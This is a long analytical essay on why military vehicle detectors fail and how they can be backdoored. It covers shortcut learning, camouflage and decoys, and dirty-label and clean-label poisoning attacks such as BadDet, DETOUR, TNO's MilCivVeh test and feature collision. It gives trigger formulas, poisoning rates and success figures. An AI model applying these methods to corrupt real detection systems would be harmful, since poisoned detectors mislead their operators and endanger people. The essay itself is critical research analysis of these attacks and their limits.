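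Few public experiments compare replicas of ground vehicles with the originals, so the nearest comparison involves real tanks that resemble each other. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports 87.9% overall accuracy for recognition models trained on simulated synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which are built from radar echoes. The models recognised 99% of the D7 bulldozers but mistook 20.4% of the T-72 tanks for T-62s, an older Soviet type of similar size. Treating both as a single class, "main battle tank", raised accuracy to 92.1%. An army can accept that merged class, but merging tanks with decoys is much less attractive because someone would still have to decide which ones are real. A good replica may also resemble its original more closely than a T-62 resembles a T-72.

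A decoy's position can also reveal that it is fake. Chavez, in *Inflatable tanks are being used on battlefields in Ukraine*, describes a drone that found a cluster of tanks in a forest, where one tank standing away from the trees showed that the group was inflatable. A detector could learn that clue from correctly labelled frames, but it might learn that tanks in the open are fake, and would then misclassify real tanks there.

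### Shortcut learning

Researchers call this kind of rule a shortcut. Training rewards any clue that separates the classes in the training set, such as the background, the light or a painted letter, even if it has nothing to do with the vehicle. The green paint and "Z" markings mentioned earlier could act as shortcuts. The detector does well as long as the clue still separates the classes, so a test on similar pictures won't expose the problem.

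People often explain shortcuts with a story about the US Army that probably never happened, according to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay that collects versions going back to the early 1990s. In the story, researchers train a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees, and it seems to work perfectly. Then somebody notices that all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to detect the weather. The versions contradict each other. Some have the tanks in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. In others the network has to separate American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood cut-outs, and in one the error comes from a roll of film that somebody developed differently.

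In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford did work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Their 1964 paper mentions no such failure, and Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The group's early studies also used a processing step that removes absolute brightness. The best guess in the essay is that the legend grew out of a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference, suggesting that a network might only have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

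A network trained on images of military vehicles can often identify the vehicle type from the background alone. This has been documented with MSTAR, a public set of SAR images of ten vehicle types that American defence agencies released in the late 1990s and researchers have used as a standard test ever since. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) explains that the images of one type often share the same background. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every image and trained a network on the remaining frame of ground, which was 16 pixels wide. The network named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. The same kind of network scored 99.1% with the full image.

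The 73.3% shows that the background contains enough information to identify many of the vehicles, but a network given the whole image might not use it. Other results suggest that networks do. When Geng and colleagues, whose work Shaya cites, swapped the backgrounds of the MSTAR test images, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. Shaya also tested a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, ATRNet-STAR, by training on simple scenes such as bare soil and testing on factories, streets and woods. Accuracy dropped from 96.8% on familiar scenes to 22.8% on new ones. When he repeated the experiment with the background removed from all images, accuracy on the new scenes rose to 30.8%. The background had therefore caused some of the errors, but most of the drop remained without it.

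Pretraining on radar images didn't stop the model from using cues outside the vehicle. SARATR-X, pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images, correctly identified 79.2% of MSTAR vehicles after they had been removed from the images, 6 points more than the network pretrained on ordinary photographs. The two scored the same on full images, so the difference didn't show up in the standard test.

These results come from programs that identify a single vehicle in a small radar image, so the percentages don't carry over to a drone camera. But the conditions behind them are common. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) describes a 2006 set of infrared videos of military vehicles in which the backgrounds are similar and static, and successive frames are almost identical. Drone archives may cover far more places, but an opponent that always puts its decoys on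 the same kind of ground would create the same link between object and background, intentionally or not.

### Vehicles that look different in war

A training set has a coverage gap when vehicles appear on the battlefield in a form it doesn't include. Before a war, an army can photograph an opponent's tanks at parades, exercises and arms fairs, where they are mostly clean and uncovered. In war, the tanks are covered with nets, branches, cages or a sheet-metal shed. The gap can exist even if every label in the peacetime collection is correct and nobody has tampered with the data.

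Stein and colleagues measured how much camouflage lowers a detector's score. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle and tested it on seven of those types. It scored 86.6 mAP on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 pictures of camouflaged ones collected from the web. By type of camouflage, it scored 54.1 on vehicles covered with branches and other foliage, 60.4 on those under netting, and 75.4 on those with multi-spectral camouflage, a covering that changes the surface but leaves the outline fairly clear.

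The photographs were mostly ground-level close-ups in which the vehicles were still easy to see. The detector's main difficulty was identifying the type of vehicle, such as telling one tracked howitzer from another. Camouflage might hide a vehicle altogether from a drone high above, so these figures may well understate the problem for overhead imagery.

When training data lacks a certain kind of image, adding it for only some vehicle types can make a network worse at recognizing the others in such images. Shaya's radar experiments showed this with viewing angles rather than disguises. A network trained on 40 vehicle types had 22.4% accuracy on images taken from an angle 45 degrees steeper than in its training images. He then added training images from the steeper angle for only 30 of the types. Accuracy on the other 10 at that angle fell to 9.0%, and the network assigned 89.5% of their images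 to one of the 30 types. It had apparently learned to associate the steeper angle with only those 30 types.

Disguises could work the same way, though these experiments have not shown it. If a training set contains netted tanks and netted howitzers but no netted rocket launchers, a detector may learn to associate netting with tanks and howitzers. An opponent could exploit this by driving its ordinary vehicles around under nets while keeping the wartime appearance of its most valuable system hidden.

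### Repainting and retraining

Once a disguise is in use, the other side can photograph it and retrain its detector to recognize it. But after engineers have retrained on thousands of images of striped trucks, Todd Humphreys told RFE/RL, "the paint scheme could be changed and the cycle starts again."

Repainting a truck takes some paint and a few hours of a crew's time, and repainting a thousand trucks takes a thousand times as much. The work for the side with the detector depends mostly on the number of patterns. For each new one, it has to film the paint, find and label the frames, train and test the detector, and install the update on drones that may already be at the front. That takes about the same effort whether ten trucks carry the pattern or a thousand. Painting a new pattern on a few important vehicles is therefore worth the effort, but repainting the whole fleet to beat one detector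 is not.

Time may matter more than money. If each sighting yields ten usefully different frames, collecting 3,000 images takes 300 sightings, and the disguise protects the trucks in the meantime. The other side gets enough images sooner if the disguise spreads quickly through the fleet.

Artificial images can shorten the wait. Stein and colleagues used an image-editing model to add camouflage to their photographs, and the edited images made up a quarter of the training mix. The detector's score on real camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, which recovered about 44% of the loss. Making these images required no photographs of camouflaged vehicles, but people had to remove pictures in which the model had enlarged or deleted a gun barrel. Simply drawing black bars across the vehicles raised the score to 62.6, which is useful to a defender who doesn't yet know what the next disguise will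 look like.

The editing model did badly with largely unfamiliar camouflage. Training on its images of multi-spectral camouflage lowered the detector's score on that type from 75.4 to 70.9. After the team adjusted the editing model with 14 pairs of images, each showing a real camouflaged vehicle and the same picture with the camouflage edited out, the score rose to 76.5. A larger share of artificial images raised it to 79.8 but lowered the average over all types of camouflage. So a handful of real pictures may be enough to start retraining a detector against a new pattern, at least for close-ups like these.

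Engineers could also try to make the detector less sensitive to paint in general. A detector that accepts any truck-shaped object, whatever its colours, needs no retraining when the stripes change, but it will also mark civilian traffic on the same road. Geert De Cubber described this risk to RFE/RL, saying that software that learns to find military buses shouldn't extend the category to school buses.

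Decoys go through a similar cycle. An essay in War on the Rocks by the founder of a decoy company, who served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, argues that an imitation signature may work during a short "window of first exposure", before the other side trains its classifiers on confirmed examples. He presents this as a hypothesis, since outsiders can't observe how military classifiers decide, and he doesn't know how long the window lasts. By his figures, replacing decoys that the other side has learned to recognise is expensive. A high-end inflatable armoured vehicle costs $10,000 to $100,000, while a small attack drone costs about $400 without its sensor and explosive. To justify its price, an inflatable has to do more than use up cheap drones, for instance by protecting a real vehicle or hiding an advance.

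A conspicuous disguise can also help the side it is meant to fool. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, studied printed patches designed to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses from detectors in drone pictures. The patches often fooled the detector, but they were on average 24% more detectable than the vehicles underneath. Few civilian trucks have black-and-white stripes, so after retraining the stripes could become the best clue that a truck is military, and Russia could then paint them on its decoys.

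## Poisoned images that plant a hidden trigger in a detector

In a backdoor attack, an opponent who can edit the training set adds a small pattern, called the trigger, to some of the images and gives those images false labels. The detector learns to connect the trigger with the false label, just as it might accidentally learn to connect stripes with military trucks. It then works normally until the trigger comes into view. This is called dirty-label poisoning because the labels are false.

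The method originated with image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), work published in 2019 achieved very high success rates by stamping a small patch on a modest share of the training images and relabelling them. Detectors have proved harder to corrupt this way, and a Dutch test on military vehicles left it unclear whether the trigger had any effect.

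### How the detector learns the trigger

Suppose an opponent wants a detector to call a tank a truck whenever a certain printed square is on the hull. The opponent first picks some of the training images to poison. The poisoning rate is their share of the whole set, so a 5% rate in a set of 10,000 images means 500 poisoned images.

The opponent then inserts the trigger into each of the 500. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, give the usual formula:

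x′ = x(1 − m) + t·m

Here x is the brightness of a pixel in the original picture, t is the brightness of the trigger at the same spot, and m is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the trigger's strength. Outside the square, m is 0 and the picture is unchanged. Inside it, a dark hull pixel of brightness 60 under a white trigger pixel of brightness 240 becomes 150 if m is 0.5. If m is 0.1, it becomes 78, a change a person could easily overlook. If m is 1, the trigger replaces that part of the picture.

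Next, the opponent changes "tank" to "truck" in the labels of those images and leaves the boxes where they are. The engineers, who know nothing of this, train on the mixture as usual:

total loss = loss on clean images + loss on poisoned images

The clean images train the detector to label tanks as "tank", and the poisoned ones train it to label tanks with the square as "truck". It can learn both because the square distinguishes the two groups. Months later, somebody attaches a printed copy of the square to a real tank, and the detector labels it a truck.

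The trigger works only if the detector learns to recognise the square. Otherwise, the detector is trained on contradictory labels for tanks that look alike, and the same arithmetic applies as for decoys. With 5% of the tank images labelled "truck", the tank score settles near 0.95 and the square makes no difference. With 40%, the tank score drops to about 0.6 and the truck score rises to about 0.4. Those scores are close enough that small differences between images can make the detector misclassify some ordinary tanks, with or without the square.

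A standard test can easily miss a working backdoor, because the held-back images don't contain the trigger. In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) poisoned a Faster R-CNN detector, and its mAP on ordinary images fell only from 37.4 to 36.9. Engineers who saw only the 36.9 would have no reason to suspect a backdoor. Testing on images from the same poisoned archive doesn't help either, because about 5% of them carry both the trigger and the false label, so a detector that makes the planted error is scored as correct. To expose the fault, the engineers would need correctly labelled images that contain the trigger, and they don't know what the trigger looks like.

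### The four goals in BadDet

In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) applied the method to detectors. Their attacker publishes a poisoned dataset online and takes no part in training. They defined four goals for the attacker, each with a different way of falsifying the labels.

The trigger was a small chessboard pattern blended into the image at half strength, and the target class was always "person". The attack success rate is the share of attempts with the trigger present in which the detector makes the error the attacker intended.

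| Goal | Change to the labels | Poisoning rate | Trigger size (pixels) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent an object | Add a "person" box around the trigger | 10% | 9 × 9 | 95.4–98.3% |
| Misclassify one object | Rename each object that carries a trigger "person" | 30% | 29 × 29 | 59.4–88.2% |
| Misclassify all objects | Put one trigger in the corner of the image and rename everything "person" | 30% | 49 × 49 | 47.4–75.7% |
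| Make an object disappear | Delete the box of each person who carries a trigger | 20% | 29 × 29 | 55.3–80.0% |

The ranges cover two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. YOLOv3 is a fast design that finds and names objects in a single pass. Chan and colleagues trained each detector on PASCAL VOC and on COCO.

Inventing an object was the easiest goal, and it needed the fewest poisoned images and the smallest trigger. The detector only has to memorise the chessboard, whatever else is in the picture. To make a person disappear, it has to learn that a small patch overrides everything else that looks like a person. The same patches hid fewer than 5% of people from clean detectors, so the disappearances weren't caused by the patches covering people up. A lower detection threshold wouldn't have recovered many of the missing people either, since more than 80% of them scored below 0.15.

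Making an object disappear also requires many training images that contain it. When Chan and colleagues chose "sheep" as the target instead of "person", the poisoning rate was only 1% and the success rate fell from 67.3% to 37.2%. They attributed the drop to the small number of sheep in the dataset. The change had little effect on the other three goals, because an attacker can add a false "sheep" label to any image. An opponent trying to hide a rare missile launcher would face the same shortage, since it could only poison images in which the launcher appears.

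Further training on clean images removed some of these backdoors but not others. Chan and colleagues poisoned detectors on COCO and then trained them further on clean PASCAL VOC images, much as an engineer would adapt a borrowed model. The trigger still made the detectors report nonexistent people in more than 92% of attempts and miss real people in 51% to 63%. Misclassification fell to between 14% and 18%. Chan and colleagues attribute this to differences in what the two datasets include in the same class. For example, PASCAL VOC's "tv" class includes computer monitors and laptops, while COCO's contains only televisions. After the clean training, the trigger made the detectors label 38% of cars as people, but only 5% of televisions.

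Later attacks aim to cause several kinds of error with a single backdoor. *AnywhereDoor* (2025) describes a backdoor that lets the attacker choose among many errors after the detector is in use. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), an attack called Detector Collapse can make a detector misclassify objects, miss them and report ones that aren't there, all at the same time and across the whole scene.

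### Errors in measuring success

*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) showed that the usual success rate can overstate an attack's effect. A detector can draw two boxes around the same object, and the usual measure counts the attack as successful if one box has the false label, even if the other has the correct one. A success rate of 88% therefore does not necessarily mean that the detector stopped recognising 88% of the objects.

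They therefore also measured how often detectors still reported the true class. When they repeated BadDet's attack on single objects with COCO, three detectors reported the false class in more than 99% of cases, but they also reported the true one in 45% to 76%, depending on the detector. For a tank with a trigger, that would often mean one box marked "truck" and another marked "tank". An operator who saw both would at least look again. Without an operator, a drone's response would depend on how its software handles overlapping boxes, which these experiments didn't cover.

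The untargeted disappearance attack by Luo and colleagues uses a trigger that is meant to hide an object of any class, so the attacker needn't decide in advance what to protect. They put a white patch on 5% of the training objects, covering 1% of the area of each object's bounding box, and shrank those boxes to zero width and height. They argued that this would arouse little suspicion because annotators often miss objects in crowded pictures. With the patch on every object in the test images, the poisoned Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 10.6, compared with 35.2 for a clean detector on the same images.

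However, mAP can also fall when the detector still finds the object. Dunnett and colleagues counted object by object and found that the attack hid 44% of objects from Faster R-CNN, 29% from FCOS and 98% from DINO, a newer design. Much of the fall in mAP came from duplicate boxes and from phantom boxes near the object, which the zero-sized training boxes had probably caused.

An attacker can't reliably fix these weaknesses by poisoning more images. In experiments by Dunnett and colleagues, a higher poisoning rate either made little difference to the disappearance attack or ruined the detector's performance on clean images. For misclassification, Faster R-CNN and FCOS kept producing duplicate boxes even when every suitable image carried a poisoned object. The researchers concluded that altering data alone is an unreliable way to plant a strong backdoor in a detector.

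Their own attack works much better, but only because the attacker also controls the training. It adds a penalty to the loss for every object that carries the trigger. In simplified form:

penalty = −ln(1 − q)

Here q approaches 1 as the detector becomes more confident of the object's true class. This penalty reverses the ordinary class error, so training penalizes the correct class. With this penalty and a poisoning rate of 50%, the trigger hid at least about 97% of objects in COCO images. In the misclassification attack, detectors still identified the true class in at most 3.2% of cases. However, the original BadDet attack did better against one detector, YOLOv5.

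An opponent who slips images into an archive can't change the training loss. To change it, the opponent would have to run the training or supply a finished model. The highest success rates for detector backdoors therefore require more access than data poisoning alone provides.

### Triggers in front of a real camera

Most of these experiments add the trigger to the image file. In the field, soldiers would have to put it on a vehicle, where a camera would capture it from an unpredictable distance and angle, perhaps through dust or in poor light.

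Luo and colleagues printed their patch, stuck it on everyday objects such as scissors and a mobile phone, and filmed them with an iPhone. In the published pictures, the detector misses the objects with the patch and finds the others. The study gives no success rate for this test, so the pictures show that the attack can work but not how often.

Dunnett and colleagues measured how much less effective a digitally trained trigger is when it is physically placed on a traffic sign. They trained detectors on pictures with a blue square added digitally and tested them on photographs of real signs with a real blue square. The table shows how often the detectors missed the sign when the square was in the same place as in training.

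| Detector | Attack by Dunnett and colleagues, digital | Same attack, real signs | Attack by Luo and colleagues, real signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.8% | 59.6% | 15.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.9% | 62.0% | 0.5% |
| DINO | 97.8% | 85.2% | 27.1% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.0% | 65.6% | 38.1% |

The last column is the closest to what an opponent could achieve with data alone, and two of its four figures are below 20%. BadDet's misclassification attack on Faster R-CNN was less successful than it first appeared, because the detector gave 94% of the real signs the false label but also gave 99% of them the correct one.

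Liu and colleagues, at universities in Delft and Turku, designed their attack, DETOUR, for triggers whose position, size and angle the attacker can't control. They first measured how moving or shrinking a trigger affected attacks on DETR, a detector that relates every part of an image to every other part. They trained it with a patch in the top left corner, then moved the patch to 144 positions across the image. On average, the attack succeeded only about 4% of the time. A patch 50 pixels wide worked in 87% of attempts, but in fewer than 10% once they shrank it to 10 pixels.

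DETOUR's trigger is a mug, which Liu and colleagues photographed from several sides. They resized the pictures at random and pasted them into different parts of the training images. They tested six goals: making the detector misclassify objects, miss them or report ones that aren't there, each for one chosen class and for any class. Averaged over all positions and goals, the attack succeeded 91.4% of the time with the mug and 20.5% with a fixed patch. On clean images, mAP fell by 0.1 to 2.2 points for five of the goals, and by nearly 8 points when the goal was to make the detector report nonexistent objects of random classes.

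The comparison somewhat overstates DETOUR's advantage. The fixed patch succeeded about as often as the mug when it was in its original corner. Chan and colleagues had also shown four years earlier that an attacker can train with the trigger in random places. In their experiment, the attack meant to misclassify every object succeeded 58.9% of the time with random positions and 61.5% with a fixed one. DETOUR also uses a looser measure of success for this kind of misclassification, because it counts an image as a success if at least one object gets the false class, whereas Chan and colleagues counted objects.

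DETOUR presents its method as "a practical backdoor attack", but its success rates come from images with a photographed mug digitally pasted in, not from scenes photographed with a real mug. The attacker also supplies the trained model and poisons 30% of the images to make the detector misclassify objects, or 70% to make it miss them. An everyday object used as a trigger looks innocent in a training image, but similar objects may appear in ordinary footage and activate the backdoor before the attacker intends.

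#### Distance and satellite pictures

A trigger may be too small to register in images taken from high above. Dunnett and colleagues made theirs a tenth as wide as the object's shorter side and discarded any smaller than 4 pixels, so the object had to be at least 40 pixels across. For a tank 3.5 metres wide, each pixel can then cover no more than about 9 centimetres of ground. A low-flying drone can take images that detailed. In a satellite image with half-metre pixels, the same tank is 7 pixels wide and its trigger would be smaller than one pixel. A trigger 4 pixels wide would measure two metres on the ground.

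Research on backdoors in satellite imagery began with classifiers. Brewer and colleagues planted backdoors in them in 2022, as did Dräger and colleagues in 2023. Classifiers don't draw boxes around individual objects, so those experiments can't show whether a trigger would make a detector miss or mislabel one vehicle among many.

Slides for *ODSCAN*, a later method of checking detectors for backdoors, use a roundabout in what appears to be an overhead image to illustrate the types of attack. Depending on the attack, the trigger makes the detector label the roundabout an airport, miss it, put its box in the wrong place or detect a second one. The example does not measure how often these attacks succeed, and a roundabout is far larger than a tank. The slides also cite two rounds of TrojAI, a series of backdoor tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

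### TNO's test on military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues tried BadDet on military vehicles. They couldn't find a large public collection, so they assembled a small one, MilCivVeh, from online pictures. It has 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks.

They chose BadDet's third goal, in which one trigger changes the class of everything in the image, and made "military truck" the target class. Their trigger was a colourful square blended into the top left corner at 80% strength. They tried nine sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels wide. In every poisoned image they changed all the labels to "military truck".

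The detectors were YOLOv3 and the much newer YOLOv10. The team took versions already trained on other images and trained them further on MilCivVeh. It then tested each detector with the patch in every test image to measure the attack success rate, and again with no patches to measure the F1 score. The ranges below cover all nine patch sizes.

| Detector | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | F1 score on clean images |
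|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7% |

The attack's highest success rate was 52.2%, against YOLOv3 at a poisoning rate of 40%, but that detector's F1 score on clean images had fallen from 94.2% to 71.5%. Engineers with a correctly labelled test set would notice the drop and would not put the detector into service. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the damage was easier to overlook, but the attack succeeded at most one time in ten.

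BadDet had been much more successful with civilian photographs. Chan and colleagues reported 48.5% on COCO and 75.7% on PASCAL VOC for the same goal, using YOLOv3, a 49-pixel trigger and a poisoning rate of 30%. TNO's best result with YOLOv3 at that rate was 28.9%.

Even TNO's lower figures may overstate what the trigger did. The detectors often called objects in clean images "military truck" about as frequently as objects in patched ones, and sometimes more frequently. The proper measure of a trigger is a difference:

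trigger's effect = error rate with the trigger − the same error rate without it

If a detector mislabels 40% of other vehicles as trucks with or without the patch, the trigger has no effect. The published results don't give the error rate on clean images for each setting, so readers can't use them to calculate how much the patch changes the error rate.

The results for different patch sizes also cast doubt on whether the patch triggered the errors. The attack's success rate didn't rise with patch size, although a larger patch should be easier for a detector to learn. At a 30% poisoning rate, the smallest patch had the highest success rate against YOLOv10, at 39.4%, while none of the larger ones exceeded 24.0%. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that the errors seem to have come more from the false labels than from the patch.

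In a DETOUR experiment, Liu and colleagues added a faint patch to the training images and changed the labels. The resulting detectors correctly classified only 40% to 60% of objects in clean images, compared with more than 90% for detectors trained with a clearly visible patch. The detectors trained on the faint patch could not pick it up, so they fitted the false labels by associating ordinary features of other objects with the target class.

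TNO's patch wasn't faint, so something else must explain its weak effect, and the small size of the dataset may be the reason. At a poisoning rate of 30%, fewer than 440 MilCivVeh images carried the patch, compared with about 35,000 images at the same rate in DETOUR's experiments on COCO. A few hundred examples may be too few to teach a detector to respond to a square in the corner, but enough false labels to make it worse at recognizing trucks. TNO could have tested this by running the same attack on an equally small set of civilian photographs. Without that test, the gap between its results and BadDet's can't be attributed to anything special about military vehicles, especially since TNO also used a different patch and target class.

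The test has other limits, most of which Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge. The objects in MilCivVeh are relatively large, and most of the pictures show vehicles from the ground rather than the air. The TNO team added all the patches digitally, during testing as well as training. It also tried only one of BadDet's four goals, the one with the lowest success rates on COCO in the original study. In that study, making a detector report a nonexistent object worked more than 95% of the time with a third of the poisoning rate, but the TNO team did not test whether a patch could make a detector report a tank in an empty field.

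Liezenga and colleagues draw the "careful conclusion" that patch attacks could threaten military detectors. Their results are better evidence that false labels on a third of a small training set will spoil a detector. Even at a 20% poisoning rate, an attacker would have to alter and mislabel a million frames in a collection the size of Ukraine's, and the attack worked at most 10% of the time on MilCivVeh.

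## Poisoning when every label is correct

The backdoors described so far depend on false labels. An opponent who controls only the scene can't supply those labels, because an honest annotator who sees a tank with a printed square on its hull will still label it "tank". Such an opponent is limited to clean-label poisoning, in which every label is correct. Researchers have planted backdoors this way, but nearly always by editing the pixels of stored images, which this opponent can't do either.

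### A marking painted only on trucks

Suppose an army paints a white ring on its trucks and nothing else. The other side's drones film the trucks, and annotators correctly label them "truck". A year later the army paints the same ring on its tanks, hoping a detector trained on that footage will classify them as trucks.

Success depends on how much the detector has come to rely on the ring. In a very simple model, the detector decides between truck and tank by adding up two clues:

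evidence for "truck" = *a* × shape + *b* × ring

Shape is +1 for a truck and −1 for a tank. Ring is 1 if the vehicle has a ring and 0 if it doesn't. A positive total means "truck" and a negative total means "tank". The weights *a* and *b* start at zero, and each training image moves them by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the detector currently gives the correct class. Every image moves *a*, but only images with a ring move *b*.

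At the start, *p* is 0.5 for every image. Once the shape alone brings *p* to 0.99, an image moves the weights only a fiftieth as much. When engineers retrain an existing detector, it already recognises trucks by their shape, so the new frames with rings barely change it.

The ring has more effect if the detector is trained from scratch, but still not enough to make it classify a tank as a truck. Suppose the training set has equal numbers of trucks and tanks, and a share *r* of the trucks carry the ring. Only *r*/2 of all the images then change *b*, so *b* can reach at most *r*/2 times *a*. If a tenth of the trucks have rings, a tank with a ring scores at most −*a* + 0.05*a* = −0.95*a*, and the detector still classifies it as a tank. Even if every truck has a ring, the tank's score can't rise above −0.5*a*.

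The answer changes if the ring is much easier to see than the shape, as it might be in a blurred picture. If the ring's signal is *k* times as strong, its contribution can reach *k*² × *r*/2 times that of the shape. The ring could then outweigh the shape once *k* exceeds about 1.4 if every truck has a ring, or about 4.5 if a tenth of them do. A real detector uses far more than two clues, so these numbers only illustrate the principle.

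Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) ran a similar test in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten classes and 5,000 training images per class. They put a black-and-white pattern in the corner of correctly labelled images from one class, then tested whether adding the pattern to images from other classes made the network assign them to that class. Even with the pattern on 1,250 images, a quarter of the class, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. With false labels, about 75 images had been enough. They argue that the network can already classify a correctly labelled picture from its contents, so it relies little on the pattern. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) describes the same obstacle for text.

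Even with correct labels, though, a detector may learn to rely on irrelevant clues. The radar networks that could identify a missing vehicle from the ground around it had also trained on correct labels. But the background filled much of those radar images, whereas a painted ring is small, and an archive built over several years would contain many frames of the same trucks from before anyone painted them.

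Like other disguises, the ring would also lose its effect once engineers had retrained the detector on tanks that carry it.

### Editing the pixels

Turner and colleagues got around the obstacle by making the pictures harder for the network to recognise. They used a separate network to calculate many small pixel changes that raise the loss, applied them to images of the chosen class, and then added the pattern. A person still sees a bird, but the pattern becomes the easiest feature for the network to associate with the label "bird". With 75 such images, 0.15% of the training set, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes, and accuracy on ordinary images did not appear to drop. When they altered all 5,000 images of a class, the network depended so completely on the pattern that it misclassified that class whenever the pattern was absent.

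Adding a little random noise to the pictures before adding the pattern also tended to help the attack, but a lot of noise ruined it. Dust, dusk and distance also make trucks harder to recognise, without anyone editing a file. No one has tested whether they would make a detector rely on a painted ring. Annotators would also find such frames harder to label, and curators might throw them out.

Feature collision, an older method, works differently. Before its last layer assigns a class, a neural network turns the image into a list of numbers called features. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, started with a target picture that they wanted the network to get wrong, such as an airplane, and a base picture from the class they wanted it to choose, such as a frog. They then searched for a poisoned picture that makes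 this sum as small as possible:

(feature distance to the target)² + β × (pixel distance to the base)²

The first term makes the poisoned picture's features inside the network resemble the airplane's, the second keeps the picture looking like a frog to people, and β sets the balance between them. An annotator correctly labels the picture "frog". Training then expands the range of features the network classifies as "frog" to include the poisoned picture's, so it may also classify the real airplane, whose features are almost the same, as a frog.

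In a test with dogs and fish, one poisoned picture was enough in each of 1,099 attempts, and overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 points. But Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer, which had more adjustable weights than there were training images and so could fit almost anything. When they let every layer train, they needed about 50 poisoned pictures for a success rate of up to 60%, because training had changed the early layers so that the poisoned frog no longer shared the airplane's features.

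Feature collision is poorly suited to the battlefield even if the attacker can edit images. The attacker has to know the network's weights. The attack also affects one particular picture instead of responding to a trigger, and no army knows in advance the exact frame that a drone will take of its tank.

More recent attacks on classifiers need less preparation. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculates its trigger from a formula, without training a network or seeing any of the data. On CIFAR-10, 20 altered images (0.04% of the training set) gave a 95.72% success rate, with a trigger strength of only 10 on a brightness scale of 255. On IN-100, a larger image collection, poisoning 0.4% of the images gave a success rate of more than 83%. The best clean-label attacks no longer fit the description in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), which said that such attacks generally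 need more poisoned images and succeed less often.

All of these methods still require access to the stored images. A pattern as faint as *Checkerboard*'s would presumably disappear in changing light and video compression if it were painted on a truck. Liezenga and colleagues call clean-label attacks more realistic than dirty-label ones because the attacker needs only the raw data, though a military opponent may find even that hard to access.

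### Attacks on detectors

Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out on detectors than dirty-label ones, according to *Mirage* (2026), which presents a clean-label attack on detectors that use laser scans. But detectors have one weakness that ordinary classifiers lack. They also learn from the background outside the boxes, so an attacker could poison empty ground that an annotator has correctly left unboxed.

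Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, used this to hide objects without changing any annotations. They pasted small squares of random noise onto empty parts of COCO images, and the detector learned to associate the square with background. It then often missed objects that had the square on them. They also made detectors report objects that weren't there by putting the square on every hair dryer in the training set, which altered about 190 images, or 0.16% of the total. Afterwards, a square on an empty part of a picture was usually enough to produce a "hair dryer" box.

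| Detector | Images altered to hide objects | Objects hidden | Squares reported as hair dryers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9% | 96.3% |
| DETR | 100% | 50.7% | 94.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0% | 91.9% |

The squares were too small to hide the objects just by covering them. Each object was at least five times as wide and as tall as its square, and clean detectors missed at most 6.6% of them. YOLOv3 remained almost as vulnerable at a poisoning rate of 5%, where the attack hid 92.6% of objects, but at 1% it hid only 43.9%.

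The hair dryer result doesn't necessarily contradict Turner's finding that a pattern on correctly labelled pictures has little effect. Cheng and colleagues marked every hair dryer, not a quarter of them, and tested the square on empty background, where no other object's shape competed with it. Their result doesn't show that a square on a tank would make a model label the tank a hair dryer.

Of the published methods, hiding objects with a background pattern is the closest to what a scene-only opponent could do. An army can put a marked panel on bare ground, and an honest annotator will leave it unboxed. However, Cheng and colleagues pasted their squares into image files, so their results don't show whether panels filmed from a drone would have the same effect. The number of images required is also a serious obstacle. Altering 1% of the images hid fewer than half of the objects, and for two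 of the four detectors Cheng and colleagues altered the entire training set. Frames that show only panels on empty ground may also never reach an annotator, since people building a training set mostly want pictures of equipment.

A different attack needed only 20 images, but it depends on deceiving the annotators. *TransCAB* (2022), called MACAB in an earlier version, takes advantage of training software that automatically shrinks large pictures, for example to 416 by 416 pixels. The attacker changes the pixels of a large picture so that its shrunken version shows something else. For example, the annotator sees a street with a bicycle and one person, and draws a box around each. The shrunken version, which the detector trains on, also shows a second person in a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, who has no box. The detector learns to treat anyone in that shirt as background.

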